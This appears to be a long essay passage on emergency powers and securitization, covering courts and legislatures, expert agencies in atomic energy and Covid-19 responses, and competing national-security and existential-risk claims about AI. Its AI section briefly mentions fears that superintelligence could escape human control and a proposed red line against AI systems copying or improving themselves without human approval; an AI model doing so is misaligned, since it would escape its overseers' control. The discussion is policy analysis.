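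Constitutional limits on emergency powers don't always work as intended. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, identified 115 unconstitutional emergencies among 853 declarations, or about one in seven, and found that autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Surprisingly, emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve them. One explanation is that each extra requirement is another rule a government can break. The requirement is still useful because it gives a court a clear reason to rule against a government that ignores it.

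The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and more likely where the rule of law was better. Perhaps governments that normally face strict rules had more rules in their way when they had to act within days. But the risk was also higher where constitutions gave governments more room, so strict rules can't be the whole explanation. A lawful emergency isn't necessarily a restrained one either, since Orbán could change Hungary's rules before he used them.

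### How often institutions succeed

None of these studies estimates how often courts and legislatures block, narrow or reverse emergency powers. A good estimate would have to include proposals that ministers abandoned because they expected to lose, and those rarely leave a public record.

Narrowing was by far the most common result in the five democracies that Douglas compared. Legislatures weakened almost every bill, though many of the changes were small. Blocking was much less common, and it usually stopped one power in a larger package or caused a delay, as in Australia. Legislatures and courts reversed some powers outright, but a weaker measure often replaced them, or a later majority brought them back.

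The cases also differ in speed. South Korea's Assembly undid martial law within hours because it had only one declaration to cancel and the constitution required the president to comply. The British detainees waited three years for a ruling, although the judges were independent and Parliament voted every year on whether to renew the detention power. The government held that power throughout, and the members who voted to renew it could not see most of the evidence against the men.

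## What expert communities and civilian agencies can do

A member of parliament who can't see the evidence has to rely on somebody who can. In the British detention cases that meant the security services, who had raised the alarm. But many claims of emergency are about things that other people understand better, such as viruses or reactors, and those people may disagree with the minister.

### How expertise can contest a security claim

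Specialists can dispute the factual claims behind an alleged threat. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the United Nations Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and that the documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. ElBaradei was right, but the American and British governments did not need his approval to go to war, and their troops invaded less than two weeks later.

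Accepting the danger and proposing a milder measure sometimes works better. In October 2014 the nurse Kaci Hickox returned to the United States after treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone. New Jersey kept her in a tent for a weekend although she was healthy, and Maine, where she lived, then tried to confine her to her house until the end of the disease's 21-day incubation period. Federal health officials had recommended daily monitoring for people like her. A Maine judge ordered the monitoring and refused the confinement, because people without symptoms don't spread Ebola. The federal officials had no power over Maine, but their recommendation gave the judge an alternative to confinement.

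Specialists are hardest to ignore when the law makes their agency responsible for an issue before anyone calls it a threat. A minister who wants to treat the issue as an emergency must then overrule the agency or ask the legislature to transfer the agency's powers. Either step leaves a record, and the legislature can refuse.

The American political scientist Peter Haas explained in 1992 how specialists gain influence over governments. He called a network of professionals with recognized competence in a field an *epistemic community* if they share values, an account of what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Physicists in general don't qualify because they share standards of evidence but no policy goal, though a group of them campaigning for international control of atomic energy might. Haas thought such networks matter most when leaders face a problem they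 don't understand. The leaders ask for advice, which shapes what they think their interests are, and some of the specialists take jobs in ministries, where their influence can outlast the leaders. Haas had earlier found that Mediterranean governments that gave marine scientists such jobs tended to become stronger supporters of cleaning up pollution in the sea.

This explains slow cooperation better than it explains emergencies. A leader who announces a mortal threat usually claims to know what to do about it and has less reason to ask specialists. If the specialists disagree with each other, the leader can also choose the ones who agree with him.

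Trine Villumsen Berling, a Danish scholar of international relations, examined the role of science in securitization in a 2011 article. A speaker can borrow the prestige of science, as a minister does by standing next to a professor at a press conference, or can cite particular findings to support a claim. Scientific work can also settle what people take for granted long before anyone makes a speech, which can help either those who present an issue as a security threat or those who resist doing so. A politician who calls a disease an invasion sounds foolish if everyone regards it as a technical matter for doctors. But when everyone accepts a forecast of mass deaths, a politician who asks how emergency measures will affect schoolchildren sounds callous.

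The 1998 book by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had a category for such people, the *functional actor*, but hardly used it. It defined a functional actor as someone who is neither the referent object nor the securitizing actor but "significantly influences decisions in the field of security". Floyd's *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* reports that Buzan told her the term had been "pulled out of the air". She finds that most of the book's examples already have another role. A polluting company is a source of the threat, and an arms manufacturer that lobbies for rearmament is asking somebody else to securitize. The remaining role is to oppose or endorse a securitization on behalf of other people once it is under way. Experts do this with evidence, newspapers by choosing what to print, and protesters by demonstrating.

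Floyd calls this opposition a "veto", although it carries no legal force. She puts parliaments in the same category because she limits the audience to the people whom a security speech warns or promises to protect. This reading of "audience" is reasonable, but it groups scientists, who can only object, with parliaments, which can refuse to grant the power.

### Experts who raise the alarm

Specialists often start a securitization. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was working on them. Some artificial intelligence researchers now warn governments about their own field. Evidence that reveals a health danger also helps make it a security matter. *Securitising infectious disease outbreaks* describes how genome mapping and laboratory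 tests showed what was new about swine flu, Ebola and the Covid-19 virus and how far each had spread, which helped officials treat them as threats.

Denmark and Sweden went through an alarm of this kind during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Rubin and Bækkeskov (*Expert-Led Securitization*, 2020) found that autonomous public health agencies led the response in both countries, without intense political battles or much public debate. Sweden tried to vaccinate its whole population, while Denmark made a single offer of vaccination to about a fifth of its people. Since the two states are very similar and faced the same virus, the science alone can't have dictated either policy.

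The pandemic was milder than many had feared, and several hundred Swedes, most of them young, developed narcolepsy linked to the vaccine. The Swedish agency had good reasons for its plan at the time. But politicians who might have asked whether healthy teenagers needed the vaccine had left the question to the experts, and nobody else had a formal role in answering it.

Roxanna Sjöstedt has compared both countries' handling of swine flu with their handling of Covid-19. According to Lund University's summary, *Sjöstedt on pandemics, securitization, and the importance of functional actors*, she argues that people outside formal decision-making may request, pre-empt, endorse or oppose a securitization, and that their relationship with the politicians does much to shape the response. We therefore can't predict from an agency's independence whether it will support or oppose securitization.

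### Atomic energy: civilian control of a security matter

American physicists have been on both sides. During the Second World War the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the atomic bomb, under General Leslie Groves. In October 1945 Congressman Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted for the War Department, to govern atomic energy in peacetime. It proposed a part-time commission to set policy and an administrator to run the programme, and allowed serving military officers to hold these posts. It also set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. May's committee held one day of hearings, then had to reopen them after an outcry.

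Much of the outcry came from younger scientists at the project's laboratories in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. The epistemic community was divided, since some of the most famous physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos, endorsed the May-Johnson bill. The younger scientists formed associations, sent delegates to Washington, taught senators some nuclear physics and wrote for the newspapers. They argued that the bomb could not stay secret for long, since other countries would work out the physics, and that military control would drive researchers away. President Truman withdrew his support from the bill. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, under which five full-time civilian commissioners would control the programme and the government would own all fissionable material.

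The scientists still treated atomic energy as a security issue, but they spoke on behalf of humanity, against the Army's claim on behalf of the nation. This was a macrosecuritization. *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of essays that many of them supported, warned that without international control the bomb could destroy civilization. Governments took international control seriously for a while. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and some of them describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare opening for proposals to hand all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the American version, the Baruch Plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance.

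Before the bomb existed, Szilard, who later fought the May-Johnson bill, tried to persuade physicists to keep their fission research secret. Katja Grace, in a study that Hatz covers, concludes that his effort had limited success but probably contributed to the censorship that followed.

In February 1946, within days of Truman's public endorsement of civilian control, Americans learned that a Soviet spy ring had operated in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with documents that led to Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the wartime atomic project. In March Senator Arthur Vandenberg persuaded McMahon's committee to add a military board, which could review any of the commission's business that it thought relevant to national defence and could appeal to the president. Scientists and their allies protested that this amounted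 to a military veto, and Congress received many letters. In April Vandenberg accepted a narrower version that confined the board to military applications. The House later voted to reserve a place on the commission for the armed forces, but the final bill omitted this.

The campaign did much less to limit secrecy. McMahon's first draft had a section on the "dissemination" of information, based on the assumption that basic science would circulate freely. His committee replaced it with a section on "control". This created a category called *restricted data*, which covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. The definition included new discoveries as well as wartime files, so a physicist's new idea could in principle be secret as soon as it was conceived. Anyone who passed on such data in order to harm the United States could face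 the death penalty. The act also ended most cooperation with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

Civilian control made a practical difference. When the armed forces asked for custody of atomic bombs in 1948, Truman kept them with the Atomic Energy Commission. He did not give the Air Force any complete weapons until 1951, during the Korean War, and he gave it only a few.

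The commission's scientists had less success when they proposed a different policy. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, a committee of scientific advisers chaired by Oppenheimer unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners sided with them, three to two, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. Although the advisers' agency was responsible for nuclear weapons development, they had to argue in secret. Scientists had beaten the War Department in 1945 by going to the public, but by 1949 a law they had helped to pass made it a crime to disclose restricted data in making a public case.

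Oppenheimer's advice later counted against him. In November 1953 William Borden, a former senior aide to Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and the country's secrets, and the commission, now under Lewis Strauss, suspended his security clearance. Oppenheimer had been close to communists before the war and had lied to security officers about being approached on behalf of Soviet intelligence. The commission had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947.

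Oppenheimer's hearing in the spring of 1954 had some of the faults that British judges found in control orders half a century later. The commission's lawyer used documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and he benefited from FBI wiretaps on their conversations with their client. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. On 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired, the commissioners agreed, four to one. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among them, dissented. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

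The civilian commission removed Oppenheimer. The scientists' campaign had narrowed the Army's claim by shifting power to civilians, but it left intact the belief that atomic knowledge was a mortal danger and wrote that belief into the statute the commission had to enforce. The Army might well have treated Oppenheimer worse, and sooner. But Congress had given the commission a security agency's duties, and under pressure from the White House and the FBI, the commissioners acted as a security agency would.

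### Sweden and Denmark in spring 2020

Comparing Sweden and Denmark comes close to a controlled test of what happens when an agency keeps or loses control of an issue. In February 2020 the health agencies of both countries were still treating the new coronavirus as something to monitor. They had led the response to swine flu and expected to lead this one.

The Danish agency lost control within two weeks. On 27 February, when Denmark confirmed its first case, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen summoned the cabinet's security committee, whose regular members include the ministers of justice, defence and foreign affairs. The heads of the intelligence services attended, and this time the health officials did too. Parliament later asked five professors to examine what followed, and its *Managing the Covid-19-Crisis* (2021) summarizes their report. Under Denmark's emergency plans, the Danish Health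 Authority should have led the response. The government did not formally abandon that rule, but it set up a coordinating group under a senior Justice Ministry official, and the Prime Minister's Office took charge of details it normally left to others.

On 11 March Frederiksen announced a partial lockdown and asked parliament to suspend its rules so that it could pass the necessary bills in a day. Her party governed alone without a majority and she had not negotiated with the other parties beforehand, but they voted for the bills unanimously. The legislation moved power from regional epidemic boards to the health minister, let ministers depart from existing laws, and reduced the Danish Health Authority to an adviser. In March and April parliament passed 22 laws on Covid-19, which gave ministers 51 powers to make rules by ministerial order, and ministers issued 47 orders.

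The government announced on 13 March that it would close the borders. The Danish Health Authority had not recommended this, and its director, Søren Brostrøm, said so publicly. The professors found that the authority had insisted on its duty to give frank advice, and that the government tended to tell parliament and the public that its measures strictly followed the health authorities' advice. In Berling's terms, the government was borrowing the prestige of experts it had overruled, and members of parliament may have thought they were voting for the experts' plan.

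The professors also criticized the health authorities, which they thought had relied too much on their experience with influenza and adapted slowly. They listed the Danish Health Authority's reluctance to give the government the answers it was asking for as another weakness, though the agency could equally have been doing its job. Officials in the Prime Minister's Office had asked about the danger in January, and on this occasion the politicians were right to be more alarmed than the specialists.

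In Sweden, the Public Health Agency remained in charge of the Covid-19 response, and its chief epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, became the face of the policy. Larsson (2021), in *The Swedish Covid-19 strategy and voluntary compliance*, attributes this mainly to the constitution and the conventions around it. Swedish agencies are legally independent of ministers, an arrangement that dates from when reformers wanted officials to be loyal to the law rather than the king. A minister who tries to run an agency directly can face a parliamentary committee for "ministerial rule". The constitution allows a state of emergency only in war, and regions and municipalities run most health and care services.

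Prime Minister Stefan Löfven told Swedes in a televised address on 22 March that lives, health and jobs were at risk. This resembled a securitizing move, but he asked people to take responsibility for themselves and each other and did not ask for special powers. Restaurants and schools for younger children stayed open. The main compulsory rules that spring were a ban on entry from outside Europe, a limit on public gatherings (500 people at first, then 50) and a ban on visits to care homes. In April parliament gave the government temporary power to close businesses, which it never used. A broader law came into force only in January 2021.

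Under a strict reading of the theory, this would be a failed securitization. Larsson objects that the government understood the danger and chose to follow the rules, and that scholars who expect every serious threat to lead to rule-breaking will misread countries like Sweden. Larsson is persuasive about the government's motives, but it is less clear that the rules left the government so little choice. The Swedish inquiry thought it had more.

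The Swedish COVID-19 Commission's *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021) criticized the country's "slowness of response". It found that the first measures had not stopped or even substantially limited the virus's spread, and that Norway and Denmark had acted more firmly and passed new laws sooner. By the end of June 2020, Sweden had recorded roughly five times as many Covid-19 deaths per person as Denmark. Institutions were not entirely to blame. Many people from the Stockholm region spent the last week of February in the Alps, and regions with school holidays that week had appreciably higher excess mortality that spring.

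The Swedish COVID-19 Commission's final report (2022) said that the government should have temporarily closed shopping centres, restaurants and other indoor meeting places in mid-March 2020. The commission accused the Public Health Agency of demanding evidence when it should have taken precautions, and the government of accepting the agency's judgement largely uncritically until late autumn. But it concluded that relying mainly on voluntary advice was "fundamentally correct", and it doubted that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary. Sweden's excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 was among the lowest in Europe. Critics of lockdowns and critics of Sweden can both quote the report, but the commission's criticism concerns a few weeks in which the agency's caution about evidence delayed action.

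Officials had plenty of warning from China and Italy. *Coronapandemin* (Ekengren, Engström and Rhinard) calls the pandemic a "creeping crisis", in which authorities know a good deal about a slowly growing threat but act late. Jørgen Grønnegård Christensen, who led the Danish inquiry, told the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter (*Dansk rapport*, 2021) that Sweden had kept working within its old plan although it faced something different. An agency already responsible for an issue usually has such a plan, and its staff have spent years learning to trust it.

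Denmark then had to rein in its emergency powers. Parliament had set the main law to expire in March 2021. According to The Local's *Think tank calls on Danish parliament to seize back Covid powers* (2020), the think tank Justitia argued in June that the powers had been justified in March but that parliament should already be preparing a replacement. In November the government ordered farmers to kill all the country's mink because of a mutated virus, then had to admit that it had no legal authority to order this for healthy herds. The epidemic law that replaced the old one in 2021 lets a parliamentary committee block many of the minister's restrictions before they take effect. Health experts regained some influence through a new advisory commission, but the power to block restrictions went to politicians.

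In a later evaluation for the Danish parliament, *Evaluering af den danske håndtering af covid-19-pandemien*, Kjellberg, Westergaard and colleagues (2025) judged that Denmark had handled the pandemic well overall. They accept that central control may be necessary at the start of a crisis, but found that it had strained democratic legitimacy and recommend separating political and professional decisions more clearly. *Covid-19 i Danmark*, an article that draws on the 2021 inquiry, similarly attributes the democratic problems more to how the government managed the crisis than to the crisis itself.

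### What protected the agencies

Sweden's rule against interference is narrower than often assumed. It prevents ministers from telling an agency how to decide a particular case or apply a law, but the government as a whole can still issue regulations or ask parliament for new laws. The Swedish COVID-19 Commission thought the government could have overcome the obstacles if it had tried. In late autumn 2020, the government restricted alcohol sales in restaurants and limited public gatherings to eight people without a prior request from the Public Health Agency. The agency had kept control that spring partly because ministers trusted its advice and thought it improper to overrule it.

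That custom still gives agencies some protection. A Danish prime minister could take over the response at once because ministers there head their agencies and can instruct them. A Swedish prime minister would have had to do something that looked improper, in public, and defend it before parliament's constitutional committee. But custom protects an agency only while politicians respect it, and Swedish politicians never had to choose between the agency and a measure they badly wanted.

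The Danish Health Authority kept its freedom to speak but lost its formal powers, because they rested on an ordinary statute that a unanimous parliament could rewrite in a day. Members of the Atomic Energy Commission had better protection on paper, since they served fixed terms and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But the commission's advisers had no such protection, and they couldn't do the work without a clearance. When the work is secret, whoever controls access to it can remove an expert without dismissing anyone.

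Protecting an agency from ministers also weakens accountability. In a democracy, the Swedish commission observed, "citizens can call their government, but not a government agency, to account". It thought responsibility for the assessments behind the whole policy should not have rested on one person, the agency's director-general. The agency appointed an outside reference group in April 2020, but only after it had chosen its approach. Scientists who disagreed had to make their case in the newspapers, where 22 of them published a fierce attack on the strategy that spring. They could do this because the figures were public and they could not lose their jobs for it. The government didn't change course, but its critics had helped to open the policy to public scrutiny, and pressure from the opposition led the government to appoint the commission of inquiry in June, earlier than it had intended.

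In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission held most of the data on fallout from nuclear tests and repeatedly assured the public that the danger was small, so American critics of testing had to find their own figures. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's milk teeth, eventually hundreds of thousands of them, to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that settles in bones and teeth. They found that the amount had risen steeply in children born during the years of heavy testing. One of the survey's doctors presented the results to a Senate committee in 1963, the year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground. The survey was only one influence on the treaty, but its organizers did not need clearance to do the research or permission to publish it.

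## Rival security claims about artificial intelligence

The St. Louis survey worked because anyone could collect teeth. Outsiders can't examine the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems as easily because a few companies own them. Many of the people who warn governments about AI work for those companies or used to, and they disagree about what AI endangers. Some fear that a rival country will use it to dominate theirs, while others fear that AI itself could wipe out humanity or take control from it. Other experts think that neither fear justifies measures outside ordinary politics.

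### What AI is supposed to threaten

Governments find it easiest to act on claims that the nation is under threat, because they already have ministries, budgets and known adversaries. In 2018 the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members warned that the country could lose its technological lead to China. The AI race with China soon became a campaign theme, and presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a 2019 debate that America might already be losing it. A commentator in Foreign Policy (2019) shared the commission's concern about China's strengths but thought the phrase "arms race" was wrong and counterproductive, and wanted the two countries to talk.

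The commission warned of threats, but most of its proposals were ordinary policy measures. It wanted more money for research, better-trained officials and subsidies for chip factories. Congress approved such subsidies in 2022 after long bargaining.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI and later founded an AI investment firm, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI systems could do the work of an AI researcher. Many copies of such a system could then speed up research until they produced superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He expected superintelligence to give the country that owned it a military advantage so large that even a rival's nuclear weapons might not deter it. He therefore argued that the United States had to build superintelligence before China and stop Chinese spies from stealing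 the models. He expected the government to take charge of the work in a programme he called "The Project".

This meets the 1998 book's full definition of a securitizing move. The referent object is the United States, together with what Aschenbrenner calls the free world. He describes a point of no return and a way out that includes secrecy and state control of a private industry. He also worries that superintelligence might escape human control, but he thinks a lead in the race could provide time to address that danger. A country one or two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safe, but a lead of one or two months would be too short.

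Other people make the claim on behalf of humanity, which makes it a macrosecuritization. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. They named a mortal threat and the largest possible referent object, but they set no deadline and asked for no particular measure, so anyone could agree without committing to any action. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had come closer to a complete securitizing move. Its signers asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories continued,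 and no government imposed a moratorium.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. At meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024, the participants warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". They mostly recommended research and international rules. The Beijing group proposed "red lines", including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Corry's terms, this approach is closer to riskification than to securitization.

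Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the case for exceptional treatment in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to include important technologies such as electricity and the internet. They argue that inventions change a society only as fast as people and organizations learn to use them, which usually takes decades. That leaves time to deal with accidents and misuse through regulation, better defences and institutions that can recover from shocks. They think confining powerful AI to a few trusted hands would itself be dangerous, because it would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

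Their position resembles Wæver's first option, which was to avoid speaking of an issue as a security matter. It depends heavily on their forecast of AI's pace. AI has advanced very fast since they wrote, and although slow adoption could still give governments time, that assumption is less safe than it was. If they are wrong, ordinary politics may wait a few weeks too long for evidence, as the Swedish health agency did in March 2020. If they are right, governments that accept either emergency claim will acquire powers they didn't need and may not give back.

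### Counting words in official texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined which of these claims influential Americans make. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary", "risk" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

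The sharpest contrast was between the national security commission's report, which the two researchers date to November 2019, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codings in the report and 1.60 percent in the order. "Regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. The report also mentioned China 696 times. The researchers conclude that security and defence bodies talk about threats from an enemy, while civilian parts of the government talk about risks to manage. Most of the technical organizations and experts spoke for humanity, although Aschenbrenner spoke for the nation.

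With only 25 texts, a different selection could have changed these results. The codes may also partly reflect a document's topic rather than its stance. The Congressional Research Service, which writes impartial briefings for members of Congress, scored 43.7 percent for "militarization" in a 2020 report on AI and national security. That is four times the commission's score, but the research service is not four times as hawkish. The researchers noticed that most of the threat-based texts came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they say they had too few documents to test whether the president mattered more than the type of institution.

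The language used to justify a measure can also be at odds with the measure itself. Biden's order required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and how the models performed in safety tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reasonably compare this with what drug and aircraft makers already do. But the requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Biden used the language of risk but relied on a wartime law, unlike the commission, which had used the language of threat to ask for ordinary spending. Congress did not have to approve his reporting rule, which is partly why it was so easy to undo. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

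Comparing countries is harder still, because the same word can mean different things in different countries. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. It linked terms that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict, then examined which terms clustered around "safety".

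| | Terms closest to "safety" | Terms most central to enforcement | What officials regulate, on Guo and Zhang's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | health, security | conformity assessment, the bodies that certify products | a product that needs approval before sale |
| United States | robustness, reliability | education, employment, finance | a system whose failures each sector manages |
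| China | stability, testing | generated content, labelling | a service that must not disturb social order |

Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments are regulating different things under one name, and that this, more than rivalry, is why they can't coordinate. Their evidence that the meanings differ is good, though some of the difference comes from vocabulary and the choice of texts. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it was bound to carry the associations of both. The European texts include the AI Act, which regulates AI partly as a product and therefore has to address risks to people's health.

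Guo and Zhang go too far in treating coordination as practically impossible. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and they didn't need a common theory of safety to do so. Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have already securitized AI, but the European Union's law took three years of public bargaining, which is ordinary politics by almost any definition.

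### When the nation and humanity compete

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why governments so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers that threaten everyone. He completed a dissertation on the subject at the University of Toronto shortly before he died in March 2023. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces his summaries of his work.

In Sears's account, no world authority can act for humanity, so the great powers decide whether a macrosecuritization succeeds. They can treat the danger either as a threat to everybody, which gives rivals a reason to restrain themselves together, or as secondary to the threat from a rival, which makes restraint look like surrender. When the second, national view prevails, he argues, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared danger, and the macrosecuritization fails.

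His three case studies are the attempt from 1942 to 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He names three conditions that help decide which story prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the groups promoting each story have over their own government, and what political leaders believe about the threat. Buzan and Wæver had offered a related explanation in 2009. They thought states and civilizations hold people's loyalty better than humanity does because each has a definite opponent.

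Other scholars see different obstacles. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, connect the failed macrosecuritization of nuclear weapons and climate change with ideas about time, since anyone who calls something a threat to humanity is saying that human history might end. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, applies Sears's ideas to nuclear weapons and points out that national and human survival are often linked, because a state that helps cause a nuclear war also fails to protect itself.

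Critics of Aschenbrenner in the AI safety community soon used Sears's theory against him. They counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and 6 of "humanity", and noted that the scenario he said worried him most was China stealing a model that was about to be able to automate AI research. In their view, he was helping to create the race he claimed to describe by persuading officials that coming second would be ruinous.

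Critics also attacked Aschenbrenner's plan for using an American lead. He wants the United States to move fast now so that the government can safely slow down later. But once officials believe that supremacy is a condition of survival, they are unlikely to give up any of it. The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and in the late 1950s American politicians demanded more missiles to close a gap with the Soviet Union that didn't exist. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival about to lose the race would also have a reason to attack first, perhaps by bombing data centres. Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in AI development in a few words, although his own estimate of the cost of development suggests that very few countries could afford to break one.

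Some readers who shared these worries still sided with Aschenbrenner. They thought an agreement with China was unlikely whatever anyone wrote, governments would be safer custodians of superintelligence than companies, and better protection against theft was worthwhile regardless. Some also believed that only defence officials in Washington could get a Republican administration to take AI risk seriously. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the rivalry is fixed. If it is, his essay mostly described it, and asking people to speak for humanity instead won't achieve much. Sears's conditions don't settle this, because an unstable balance of power could produce both the national story and the failure to cooperate.

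Under Sears's definition, a macrosecuritization fails when it doesn't lead states to respond well enough to reduce or remove the danger. Aschenbrenner's critics reasoned that if national security claims lead to macrosecuritization failure, they are dangerous by definition. A commenter objected that nobody can prove a fact about the world by definition. The critics conceded that they had worded the point badly, and that states might still deal effectively with a danger after a claim on behalf of humanity had failed.

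The history of biological weapons suggests that pursuing national security can also protect humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states first dismantled their programmes for national security reasons and only then negotiated the convention. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because cheap weapons of mass destruction would help poorer enemies more than they helped the United States. Everyone became safer, although hardly anyone in the White House had needed to put humanity first. The convention protected people less than it promised, since the Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme. So what looks like a success for appeals to humanity's security owes a good deal to national security concerns, and three main cases can't show which kind of appeal generally works better.

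Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw a more useful distinction, based on which threat officials think they are defending the nation against. A government that fears terrorists using AI to design a pathogen may require safeguards in models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which protect other countries too. Even a rule aimed at a rival can have this effect, since guarding models against Chinese theft also keeps them from criminals. But a government that mainly fears China's progress has a reason to build faster and share less, and it can justify that policy on grounds of national security as well.

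Speaking for humanity also has dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a security policy for humankind would safeguard it or globalize power. Someone has to decide what humanity needs, and an organization with the authority to inspect every large data centre in the world would have enormous power without answering to voters. Most advocates of such inspections have in mind something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is far from a world government. But that agency depends on member states for enforcement, and a ban on dangerous AI might not work if it did too.

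### Security as a reason for fewer rules

In the AI race, officials and companies have often invoked security to avoid rules, whereas governments usually invoke it to gain powers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said that America would beat China by out-innovating it and should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The exceptional measure is an exemption from oversight that lawmakers might otherwise impose.

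*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by journalists at Transformer, traces how companies and investors promoted the idea of a race with China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told the journalists of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Some promoters were sincere and others wanted contracts or looser rules. The journalists also found reasons to doubt that China's priorities matched the American account of the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* cites several critics with the same doubt, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has called the race a most dangerous fiction. China is certainly investing heavily in AI, but these critics question whether its leaders are sprinting towards superintelligence. The question matters because the belief that they are makes every American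 safety rule look like an advantage for Beijing.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how the AI race affects military safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed ways to measure the risks of nuclear power. Starr held that engineers should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He proposed this during an arms race with the Soviet Union and did not treat that rivalry as a reason to leave the decision to engineers.

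Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over both jobs. In older industries, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system in a particular setting meets a limit somebody has already set, such as a braking system that might have to fail no more than once in ten thousand uses. Some AI companies use the phrase for broad assurances that a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, with no agreed number and no specific use. An officer who sees the phrase may assume that the usual checks have been done.

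Khlaaf and Myers West blame talk of existential risk as well as the arms race, since both let technologists present themselves as the people who should decide. The criticism is fair to companies that give such warnings while selling models to the military, but less fair to the many researchers who warn about extinction and want outsiders to set binding limits. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismissed fears about future capabilities as speculative, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. That progress strengthens their main point, though, because the more capable the systems are, the more it matters that nobody outside the companies has agreed to the limits on them.

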